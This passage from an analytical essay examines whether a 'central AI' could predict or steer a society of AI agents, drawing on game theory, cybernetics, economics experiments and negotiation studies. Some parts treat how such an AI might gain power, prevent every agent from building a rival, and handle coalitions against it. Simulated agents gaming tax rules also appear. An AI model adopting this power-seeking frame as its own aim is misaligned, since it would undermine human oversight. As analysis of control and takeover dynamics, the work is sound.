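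The advantage shrinks when there are many followers or the leader doesn't know what they want. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) reports that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard with two followers if they choose without randomising and settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. With three followers, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) proves that approximating the best single commitment is also NP-hard when the leader faces one follower but knows only the probability that it is each of several types. The share of the best result that an efficient algorithm can guarantee falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of types.

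*Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (2015) notes that finding the best commitment is often NP-hard in games with many steps. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, describes games in which a defender assigns guards to targets without knowing what kind of attacker will come. Ten guards can cover a hundred targets in about 17 trillion ways, too many to write out in a table. The best commitment is usually easier to find than an equilibrium, but in these games the reverse seems true. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, while a method for finding equilibria appears to run fast, though nobody has proved that it always does.

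Several of these problems become easy if the leader can do more than announce one strategy. *Generalized Principal-Agency* gives an efficient method for a leader that commits to a separate mixture for each type and sends signals that partly reveal its own action. With many followers, a best commitment is also easy to find if they can coordinate their choices, for example by following a mediator's private advice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, find the best commitment efficiently in two-player games where the leader can also promise transfers of utility that depend on the outcome. The hardness results all concern the worst case, though some of them rule out even a good approximation in that case. In an easier case, a simple commitment may do well enough. For example, the central AI gets 3 out of a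 possible 3.5 just by reserving the power.

### Rules that make the choice obvious

Some rules make one action best for an agent no matter what the others do. The fine of 5 makes high prices the best choice, and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make truthful reports the best choice. The designer then doesn't need to forecast what agents believe about each other, because those beliefs no longer affect their choices.

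Such a rule can even be free. Suppose two delivery agents each choose between an old charging standard and a new one. If both adopt the new standard, they earn 10 each. An agent that keeps the old one earns 6 whatever the other does, and an agent that adopts the new one alone earns nothing. Both keeping the old standard is a Nash equilibrium, so the agents may keep it indefinitely. Now suppose the central AI promises 7 to any agent that adopts the new standard alone. An agent that adopts it then earns 7 instead of 6 if the other keeps the old standard, and 10 instead of 6 if the other also adopts the new one. Both therefore adopt it, and the AI pays nothing because neither adopted it alone.

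A free promise of this kind works only if the target is already an equilibrium. High prices are not an equilibrium in the original pricing game, so a central AI that could only reward sellers would have to pay each of them at least 4 in every round. An AI that could fine sellers would get the same result without paying anything, as long as the threat of a fine worked.

Real agents may take a while to notice what is best for them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. It proves that a mediator can steer such agents to a chosen equilibrium without knowing how they learn. The mediator pays a little for the desired action and compensates agents when others deviate from it. In games where everyone moves at once, the average payment per round falls with the fourth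 root of the number of rounds, so it halves when there are sixteen times as many rounds.

The total payment still has to keep growing, because agents that learn this way can tolerate a total loss that grows slowly with time. If the game lasts long enough, they can ignore any fixed sum. Zhang and colleagues also found that in games with several steps, a mediator that sees only the moves agents make, and not what they would have done otherwise, can't always steer them with payments that stay below a fixed limit per round. To reach an equilibrium in which agents randomise, the mediator may have to give them advice as well as money.

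### Correcting errors as they appear

Feedback can let a controller deal with events it did not predict. A thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, whether someone has opened a window or the sun has gone in. Lange's board set the price of copper in the same way, by watching the stockpile, and central banks respond to inflation without forecasting what each firm will charge.

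Feedback control can still go wrong if the controller misjudges how quickly its corrections work. Suppose a controller tries to correct the full error it measures each round, but its orders take effect one round late. If the error is 1 in the first two rounds, it then goes to 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and repeats this cycle forever. If the controller corrects only half of each error, the error shrinks toward zero. The controller therefore needs to know roughly how the system responds to its orders, even though it doesn't need to predict the disturbances.

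W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control, identified a stricter limit in the 1950s. His law of requisite variety relates the number of possible disturbances to the number of responses a controller has. Suppose a controller faces nine possible disturbances and has three responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, so at most three disturbances can lead to the same outcome. Whatever the controller chooses, the nine disturbances will produce at least three outcomes. With a million disturbances and a thousand responses, there will be at least a thousand outcomes.

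The law of requisite variety is a lasting bound because it comes from counting, so more intelligence helps only if the controller uses it to find more responses. But the law limits detailed steering more than coarse steering, since all thousand outcomes may be acceptable when the goal is coarse. Its condition also fails when the surroundings absorb disturbances by themselves, as thick walls do for a room. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

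Feedback also corrects errors only after they occur. Strix's *Ashby Ch 12*, a summary of Ashby's work, explains why a controller that relies on errors can never be perfect. Such a controller gets information about disturbances only through the quantity it regulates, so the steadier it keeps that quantity, the less information it gets. A central AI can tolerate small errors in the price of copper, but it can't use feedback to prevent an event that would end its control the first time it happened.

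People disagree about how much a controller must know about the system it controls. Conant and Ashby proved in 1970 that, among the most successful regulators of a system, the simplest must be a model of that system. A reply in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that the theorem does not cover an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat measures the room's temperature and not the outside disturbance.

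A newer theorem is a stronger objection to this view. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. In their proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and an observer can work out the probability of each event from enough of these choices. Suppose an agent can handle goals of up to 201 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If an action has a 50% chance of a certain result, an observer can recover that chance from the agent's choices to within about 5 percentage points.

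The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. It also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely and whose odds never change, and a society of learning agents would not be such an environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of their surroundings, though the odds an observer can recover from agents that randomise are less accurate. A thermostat has one goal and needs almost no model, but a central AI that could steer a society towards many different goals over many steps would need a good one. The view that steering needs little prediction is therefore most convincing when the goals are few and simple.

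### Chaos and plans that survive it

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what even an AI with unbounded intelligence could predict. More precise measurements make a chaotic system predictable for longer, but quantum mechanics limits how precise measurements can be.

Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict the details. But some systems can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start, and in others the statistics themselves change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

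Replies in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* mostly accept the limit on prediction but deny that it limits control much. People cope with weather they can't forecast by building things that work in any weather, and a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. A capable planner can likewise choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. One commenter also notes that people already manipulate each other without being superintelligent.

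Chaos can even help a controller, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. But the controller has to keep pushing. Suppose a deviation from the planned path doubles every minute. A controller that removes 90% of it each minute leaves only a fifth of what was there a minute earlier, so the deviation soon becomes tiny. If the controller loses contact, whatever deviation remains starts doubling again. Another commenter adds that other agents, unlike the weather, can push back and can base their choices on randomness that the controller can't influence.

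### Loopholes, coalitions and the fight for control

Agents can also obey a rule while defeating its purpose. A seller facing the fine of 5 can post the high price and secretly refund part of it to the customer. If the central AI catches only one in ten of these refunds, it needs a fine above 40 to deter a gain of 4, and some sellers may not be able to pay that much. It can ban refunds, but then sellers may offer free accessories instead. To close such loopholes in advance, the central AI would have to predict the agents' inventions, which are among the hardest things to predict.

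Rules that work on agents acting separately may fail when the agents coordinate. In the charging standards example, a cautious central AI that didn't know the exact payoffs might promise a lone adopter 15 instead of 7. Adopting the new standard would still be best for each agent on its own. But the two agents together get 21 if only one adopts it (15 for the adopter and 6 for the other) and only 20 if both do. They can therefore take turns adopting it alone and average 10.5 each, at the central AI's expense. The promise must be more than 6 to work at all and no more than 14 to prevent this turn-taking, so the central AI needs at least a rough idea of what the agents earn.

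Coarse control may also miss what the controller cares about. A thermostat in the hall can keep the hall at 20 degrees while a pipe freezes in the attic. Similarly, 99.9% compliance is more than enough if a central AI wants most agents to pay their taxes, but it leaves a thousand failures if the AI wants to stop every one of a million agents from building a rival to it. For that goal, the AI would need detailed steering, and perhaps detailed prediction to find the thousand in time.

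The most serious objection is that these methods all assume the central AI already has power. It can reserve electricity only if it runs the grid, collect fines only if agents can't leave, and correct errors only if it controls something like the heating. Other agents may resist while it is acquiring that power, and some may start with more resources than it has. At that stage it would need to predict what they will do, much as the chess engine Leela, playing without a queen, wins by predicting its opponents' mistakes.

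## Whether AI lets local knowledge be handed to the centre

A central AI would have less need to guess what other agents will do if it could obtain what they know. Hayek thought most of this knowledge had to stay with the people who used it. The five views differ on whether AI changes that, and there is now some evidence on the question.

### A model with two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the most developed case that AI lets local knowledge be handed to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. No contract covers everything that could come up, so whoever owns a café decides what the contract leaves open. The managers put effort into learning what their neighbourhoods like. Afterwards the three parties divide the gains according to what each adds to every group it could join, a rule called the Shapley value. A manager who could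 run a café alone can therefore claim a larger share.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds 1 unit of value when the manager and headquarters run that café together. It adds 2 units if headquarters can coordinate that café with the other one, but only 0.2 if the manager works alone. The table shows how much of this value the manager keeps, excluding a share that is the same in all four cases.

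| | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns the café |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the manager has the local knowledge** | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| **The owner of the café also has the knowledge** | 0.27 | 0.33 |

The rule weights what a manager could do alone by one half, and what the manager could do with headquarters but without the other manager by one sixth. A manager who owns the café keeps 0.2/2 + 1/6, or 0.27. A manager who doesn't own it can do nothing alone. If only the managers have the knowledge, headquarters can't use the second café without its manager, so the first manager keeps only 1/6. If headquarters has a copy of what both managers know, it can coordinate the two cafés even when one manager leaves, and the remaining manager keeps 2/6.

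Managers who can't pass on their knowledge work harder as owners, while those who can may work harder as employees. Central ownership never weakens headquarters' incentive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that central ownership creates more value whenever the gain from coordination exceeds 1 plus three times the fraction a manager could achieve alone. In this example the threshold is 1.6 and the gain is a factor of 2, so central ownership creates more value.

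Headquarters must also be able to process what the cafés send. If it can do so for only 50 of 100 cafés, the coordination factor would have to exceed about 2.4 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If it can do so for all 100, a factor just above 1.2 would be enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes local knowledge easier to pass to the centre and easier for the centre to use. It turns paper records into data, learns unwritten skills from recordings of experts at work, and finds patterns that no person had noticed, such as signs of payment fraud. It can also process far more of a firm's information at once than any manager can. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

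### Signs of centralisation so far

Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite broader trends, mostly from the United States.

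| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Four largest retailers' share of sales** | under 15% (1970s) | over 40% (2025) |
| **Share of retail spending at firms with under 100 employees** | over 50% (1982) | about 25% (2017) |
| **Share of private-equity buyouts that add to a company the buyer already owns** | 43% (2002) | almost 72% (2020) |
| **Ten largest firms' share of stock market value** | about 19% (2010) | about 38% (2025) |

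These figures fit the predictions, but they are weak evidence about AI because most of the change predates it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that link concentration to spending on information technology, though mergers and cheap imports may also have contributed. Four large retailers also still plan separately, and each buys from suppliers it doesn't control. The only case Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite of an AI running a whole business is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude manage, and the shop failed to make a profit.

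A study of customer support tests the central claim more directly. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a company gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. The assistant had learned conversational habits that nobody had needed to write down, so at least some tacit knowledge can be transferred from the people who have it. But the company used that knowledge to make its weaker workers more capable rather than to take decisions away from them.

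### Owners who keep what they know

The café model compares arrangements by how much value they create, but it leaves out whether people will hand over knowledge that gives them bargaining power. Ekelhart and colleagues report that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect an employer to use it against them.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals would share their working knowledge with AI. The 61 participants worked in marketing, sales, management and human resources. Each worked through a realistic problem, such as a customer's demand for a discount larger than the salesperson could approve. Software turned their answers, reasoning and conversations into a reusable guide. The researchers then asked some participants to share this material with AI systems and others to share it with human professionals. Those asked to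 share with AI were less likely to agree, and they worried more about losing control and being replaced. Even those who agreed were less willing to release their conversations than their finished work or reasoning. The experiment was small and the tasks were simulated, so it is weak evidence of how often workers would refuse at a real company.

Even if an AI agent has no job to lose by sharing what it knows, its owner may want to keep that knowledge from competitors. A shipping firm whose agent knows which ports are about to become congested would give away its advantage if it let a rival's system copy the agent.

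However, an owner who wants to withhold knowledge has to refuse early. Ekelhart and colleagues describe how a worker's correction can become a log entry, then training data, then part of a new assistant. At each step it becomes harder to identify and remove. Once a model has learned from thousands of such corrections, nobody can reliably remove one person's contribution. A central AI therefore needs to obtain a piece of knowledge only once, though it would have to go back for anything the owner learned later.

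### Local agents become stronger too

AI could also move knowledge away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters often has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the local routines are already in a manual, while headquarters has the skill in marketing and managing suppliers. An AI that gave a restaurant owner those skills would remove much of the reason to belong to a chain.

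Goldfarb adds that AI lets individuals do work that once took a department. He cites an innovation contest in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. He also expects the technology to spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 already used generative AI by late 2024.

The café model can accommodate this objection. If AI raises what a manager can do alone from 0.2 to 0.8, a manager who owns the café keeps 0.57 of the value of an extra hour, compared with 0.33 under central ownership. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answered "Maybe" to the suggestion that AI would strengthen the edge as much as the centre, and cited evidence that a single AI agent often outperforms a complicated team of agents. But that evidence comes from teams working on a shared task, whereas agents in an economy have different owners who want different things.

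Stronger agents also produce more local knowledge for the centre to collect. A café manager may take months to learn what a neighbourhood likes, but a software agent could test a hundred prices in a day and change its methods after each test, so a copy of what it knows on Monday might be out of date by Tuesday. AI increases both the centre's capacity to process knowledge and the amount there is to process, and the model gives no reason to expect the capacity to grow faster.

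The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate that Hayek cared as much about how information is created as about how it is used, so a machine that absorbed all existing data would answer only part of Hayek's argument. Managers in the café model create knowledge through their own effort, but nobody in it starts a new firm or invents a product.

Acemoglu also warned about what a well-informed centre might do. He attributed the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s to Stalin's aims rather than a failure of calculation, because Stalin had enough information to find the grain and used that information to seize it. This is a reason to oppose central control, but it doesn't show that central control is impossible. Acemoglu also noted that the companies building AI centralise information as part of their business, and he favoured regulation to keep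 economies decentralised.

Some decisions will stay local for physical reasons, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the world, and a fast trading program can act thousands of times in that time. This delay sets a lasting limit on control from a single location. A central AI could station copies of itself near where decisions are needed, but each copy would then have to decide before it heard from the others.

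An economy could still become much more centralised. A reader of a Cosmos Institute essay against central planning commented that a human body is far more centralised than an ant colony, though neither is centrally planned. AI might make an economy more like a body without giving any one system all the knowledge in it.

### From Cybersyn to the AI Economist

Between 1971 and 1973, Salvador Allende's government in Chile worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer to build Project Cybersyn, an experiment in directing an economy centrally with partial knowledge. State-owned factories sent figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual values. Factory managers had a chance to fix a problem before the system reported it to higher officials. The telex network helped the government redirect supplies during a truck owners' strike in 1972, but the 1973 military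 coup ended the project before anyone could learn how well the whole system worked.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reports a much more controlled experiment, though only in simulation. Four or ten software agents moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. The agents differed in skill, which determined how much they earned from a house. An AI planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the agents. The planner could see the agents' trades but not their skill.

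The agents and the planner both learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agents sought after-tax income without too much work, while the planner sought to increase a chosen measure of social welfare. Learning is unstable when each side keeps changing the other's problem, so the researchers first trained the agents under random taxes before letting the planner optimise.

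In a simpler economy where each agent makes a single choice, the planner set essentially the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula. In the trading economy, it did better than the formula. With four agents, it raised one measure of welfare by 8% and another, equality multiplied by productivity, by 12%. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula did worse partly because it leaves out how agents affect each other. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less even though the tax didn't apply to them.

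High-earning agents in the simulation also learned to avoid tax by bunching their income into fewer years. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins and zero on the rest. An agent that earns 150 coins in each of two years pays about 133 in total, while one that earns 300 in the first year and nothing in the second pays about 73. The planner raised welfare despite this avoidance.

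The planner improved results without being given the agents' private knowledge, which supports the view that coarse steering needs little of it. But it trained by replaying the same small economy for a billion steps. A central AI could do that only with good copies of the agents, and getting those copies brings back the original problem of gathering the agents' private knowledge. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for real policy, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), by the same team, repeated the warning.

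Later work has kept the approach but not removed these doubts. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tested a new planner in the same four-agent economy, and it again raised welfare without seeing the agents' skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the researcher's choice of welfare measure and on limiting agents to the actions in the simulation. For example, the agents in the trading economy can't emigrate or hide income.

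*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple agents with 100 workers played by a language model, with incomes and occupations based on US census data. Another copy of the model set the taxes, and welfare under its schedules came within 10–35% of a benchmark based on Saez's approach. It reached 90% of the best welfare the researchers found when it waited 128 steps between tax changes, but only 62% when it waited 8, because the workers had no time to adjust. A planner that steers by trial and error therefore has to wait for its agents to settle, and some agents may never settle.

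Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two of them kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

### A planner against two markets

Fernández Salguero's 2026 benchmark compares a planner with markets more directly. It generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner receives a noisy signal of demand, calculates the required output from Leontief's equation, and sets aside reserves of essential goods. In the market, firms respond to profit margins, and prices rise or fall with shortages over ten rounds. An augmented market has smoother price changes and a larger emergency supply.

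A separate part of the program gives each system a loss, where lower is better. The loss combines eleven problems, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution. Fernández Salguero averaged it over 25 random sets of weights. He used ten training worlds and five holdout worlds, which were meant to check whether the result carries over to new conditions, and then ran 100 more.

| | Planner | Market | Augmented market |
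|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean loss, 10 training worlds** | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| **Mean loss, 5 holdout worlds** | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| **Mean loss, 100 extra worlds** | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |
| **Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis** | 7.7% | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The planner won in every world and under every set of weights. Fernández Salguero also had a program search for combinations of cyberattacks, corruption and other shocks that would defeat the planner, and it found none. The closest case was a world short of capacity, where the planner's loss was 0.237 and the augmented market's was 0.318 (lower is better). But the search took only 18 steps in each of five worlds, too few to cover ten kinds of shock.

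Fernández Salguero nevertheless says his results don't show that planning is superior, because the planner had several advantages unrelated to planning. Only the planner used the production matrix, the table of what each sector needs from the others. Firms in the market produced goods without buying any inputs, which made production easier in one way but left them unable to respond to a bottleneck further up the supply chain.

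A bigger problem is that many sectors had no firms. The program places each firm in a sector at random, so a sector has a (149/150)¹⁴⁰ chance, or about 39%, of getting none. In a representative world, 61 of the 150 sectors, or 40.7%, were empty. No firm could move into them however high the price rose, so they relied on small fixed amounts of informal and emergency supply. The planner, by contrast, set a target for every sector.

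The scoring also favoured the planner. The planner's rules raised the supply of essential goods towards 94% of demand wherever capacity allowed, and unmet essential demand was one of the main things the score measured. The market had no rationing or public reserves for those goods. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the shock.

The holdout worlds did little to expose these faults because four of the five came from the same families as the training worlds, and the fifth mainly increased demand in some sectors. The 100 extra worlds came from the same generator, so the market had empty sectors there too.

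### What a fair test would need

Fernández Salguero proposes giving firms and planners the same physical economy. Both would have to obtain inputs, wait for deliveries and pay to build capacity, and firms could enter any sector that looked profitable. The score would count only goods that reach final users. In the earlier example with electricity and steel, it would count the 12 units of electricity that households receive, not the 27 that power stations produce.

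Both sides would also need to start with the same kind of information. Households would know their own needs and firms their own methods, while a planner would have to learn about both through reports, sensors or prices, each with its own costs and delays.

The test would need to include new products, because Hayek's argument is largely about discovering them. In the current benchmark, innovation is only a penalty that grows with one of the shocks. Fernández Salguero suggests letting both planners and firms search for new methods, make investments they can't undo, and learn from failures. An independent team would design some of the test worlds after both sides had fixed their rules. He expects a planner would then win less often.

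A better test would also let each agent look for its most profitable lie, collude with others and try to fool the auditor. The current benchmark has a separate experiment in which agents exaggerate their needs by 15–140%, and penalties leave them worse off than if they had told the truth. But all the agents exaggerate at once, by random amounts, and the auditor has an independent signal of the truth that nobody can corrupt.

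In the main comparison, the errors in the planner's demand signal were random. Random errors partly cancel when a planner adds up thousands of reports, but if every agent gains by overstating its needs, the errors all inflate the total.

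## Whether a lead in capability makes other AIs predictable

A central AI that understood its agents well enough could correct for their exaggerations without an auditor, for example by knowing that one factory always asks for 40% more steel than it needs. Whether it could know every agent that well may depend on how capable it is, or only on its lead over them. If only the lead matters, progress in AI won't by itself make a society of AIs easier to predict, because the agents will improve along with the central AI.

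A central AI might be far stronger than the agents it faces, or only their equal, or it might hold copies of them.

### How much larger a predictor must be

Game theorists have studied gaps in capability using finite automata, simple machines for playing repeated games. An automaton has a fixed number of states. Its current state determines its move, and its opponent's move then determines its next state. Each player secretly picks an automaton, and the maximum number of states it may have is a rough measure of how smart the player is.

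Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that when one player's gain is the other's loss, an automaton can have far more states than its rival and still gain almost no advantage. If both automata are large, even squaring one automaton's number of states hardly changes the average result.

Neyman and Spencer (2008) calculated how large the lead must be in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*. Effective prediction means that a player can very probably make its best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs (Neyman, *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*). In matching pennies, a player needs about 2ᵏ states to do this against a rival with *k* states, or about 10³⁰ states against a rival with 100.

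Suppose the rival tosses a coin 100 times before the game and builds its automaton to repeat the results forever. To predict the repeats, a player must remember all 100 results. An automaton that can do this needs a separate state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records.

Counting states exaggerates the lead in capability that a predictor needs. A computer with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, but a predictor needs only 100 bits of memory to match that number. A much stronger central AI could easily have that much memory.

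Enough time may be harder to get than enough memory. With enough memory, the predictor succeeds in games that last much longer than *k* log *k* rounds, which is a few hundred rounds for 100 states. Neyman has conjectured that in much shorter games, even unlimited memory gives no advantage. If he is right, an agent that often switched to a new, randomly chosen method could stay unpredictable to any rival that only watched its moves.

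A central AI would not need this enormous lead if it had a copy of the 100-state automaton, including its current state. It could run the copy alongside the original using only 100 states. But it has neither a lead nor a copy when it faces an equal whose program it can't see.

### The cost of running everyone

Running a copy of an agent for a day takes about as much computation as the agent uses in a day, so running *m* different agents takes about *m* times as much as running one. A central AI with 1,000 times the computing power of one agent could simulate a society of 1,000 agents only as fast as events happened. To simulate a day in an hour, it would need 24 times that computing power. Predicting the society by simulation therefore requires a lead in computing power over all its agents combined, and that lead shrinks whenever the society adds agents.

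If the agents don't randomise, and the central AI has their exact states and inputs, a single simulation run shows which combination of choices they will make. The AI doesn't have to go through every possible combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the computation needed for a run. If 1,000 agents each have two options, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible combinations.

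If the agents randomise, the central AI can run the society many times and count how often an event happens. After 10,000 runs, its estimate of the event's probability in the simulated society will be within one percentage point about 95% of the time, whether the society has ten agents or a million. For 1,000 agents, a one-day forecast takes as much compute as running one agent for 10 million days, and comparing 100 possible policies takes 100 times as much. That is a lot of compute, but far less than simulating each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of choices possible when every agent has two options.

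Sampling is less useful for rare events. If a particular group of agents had a one-in-a-million chance of uniting against the central AI, this would appear in a set of 10,000 runs only about 1% of the time.

The central AI could save computation by using rough imitations of the agents, but being more capable doesn't automatically make it good at imitating them. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines language models that play young pupils, for example in a lesson on subtraction. The models sometimes showed more skill than the pupils were supposed to have, which the paper calls "competence leakage". Averaging over many runs doesn't remove this kind of error, because every run repeats it.

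### Tipping points and pivotal agents

Sampling works best when agents affect each other only slightly and the central AI cares about a total. If 1,000 agents each buy one unit of electricity with probability one half, the total will be near 500. If a smelter also buys either 400 units or none, with equal probability, the total will be near 500 or near 900, and extra runs won't show which. To improve the forecast, the central AI has to find out whether the smelter plans to buy.

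A chain reaction can give a small agent just as much influence. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this mechanism in 1978 using the example of a riot, and it works equally well for a market. Suppose 100 agents own the same stock. The first sells regardless of what the others do, the second sells once one other agent has sold, the third once two others have, and so on, so all 100 sell. If the second agent instead waits for two sales, only the first sells.

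If the central AI thinks the second agent is equally likely to wait for one sale or two, it can correctly forecast a 50% chance of 100 sales and a 50% chance of one. The average, 50.5 sales, will never happen. The central AI needs only one more fact to know which outcome will occur. But if it is unsure about all the agents and has an independent 99% chance of being right about each, it has only a 37% chance of being right about all 100, and a single mistake can change where the chain stops.

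### What a copy leaves out

A central AI with exact copies of the agents would make no errors about how they decide, but it would still lack their private inputs, such as messages from their owners.

A bargaining experiment shows how much these private inputs matter, even when both sides run on the same model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models agree on a quantity and a total payment for a supply contract. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. In the same-model part of the study, buyers that made the first offer asked for about 78 units on average when demand was high and 42 when it was low. Sellers that made the first offer proposed about 60, the average of the two cases.

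A seller that could experiment on a copy of the buyer would learn what the buyer does in each case, but not which case applies. With two cases, the seller could check both. With 100 private yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ cases, too many to check one by one, so the central AI would have to sample from them and know how likely each one was.

Even correct odds about the range of possible agents may not help much against a particular one. Foster and Young point out that their impossibility result covers players who make the best possible use of everything that has happened so far to form beliefs about each other's preferences. These players' beliefs become right about the range of possible opponents, but their predictions are still wrong for almost every actual opponent.

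A copy of an agent may be more useful for steering the agent than for predicting it. The central AI could try 1,000 opening offers on the copy, under both high and low demand, and send the real agent whichever offer did best on average. The central AI could do this without knowing the real demand.

### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

If an agent's owner refuses to hand over a copy, the central AI may have to rely on watching what the agent does. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what this can reveal about an agent's choices in an unfamiliar situation. They assume that the agent knows exactly what its actions do in familiar conditions and always chooses the action it believes is best. They also assume that an observer has seen the results of every action in those conditions.

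The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar population, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients, and treatment B works for all of them. The AI must now treat a population in which another drug gives everyone high blood pressure. The observer has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment if they had high blood pressure, so each treatment's overall success rate could fall anywhere in a wide range.

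| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| **If it works for none of the other 60%** | 20% | 40% |
| **If it works for all of the other 60%** | 80% | 100% |

The AI might believe that B is better by as much as 80 percentage points, or that A is better by as much as 40. Both beliefs fit everything it has done so far, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The result depends on how unfamiliar the new situation is. Suppose 90% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same. Treatment B would then work for at least 90% of the new population and A for at most 55%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. In this example, the observer can be sure whenever more than two thirds of the original patients had high blood pressure.

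Bellot and colleagues prove that watching an agent in several environments narrows the range of actions an observer must consider possible. They also prove that the observer can't rule out any action if the agent learns that something has changed but nobody knows how. The same is true if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the one it appears to pursue.

This permanently limits what a central AI can learn from past behaviour alone, however much more intelligent it is than the other AIs. The limit is a particular problem for steering because a new rule puts the agents in a new situation, as in the Lucas critique. But it doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence, such as small trials of the rule or knowledge of how a company trained its agents, which could make some beliefs much more likely than others.

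### Stronger and weaker models at the bargaining table

Several recent experiments have measured what a stronger model gains when it deals with a weaker one. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly ran four versions of its employee market at once. In two of them, each participant was equally likely to get an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

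Participants with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

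The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, and people with Opus agents rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results from Haiku.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which let them compare the effect of a model's capability with that of other factors. One factor was patience, which they set by telling the models how much value a deal would lose with each round of delay. The table shows how much each factor changed the buyer's share of the gains from a deal.

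| What varied | Change in the buyer's share |
|---|---|
| **Whether GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, or the reverse** | 35% to 52% |
| **Which of two companies' best models was the seller** | 7 to 18 points |
| **Which side was more patient, in games between GPT models** | about 26% to 67% |

Greater capability helped among models from the same company, but it mattered less than patience, which a user can set with a line of instructions. Capability also did not reliably predict results across companies. Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

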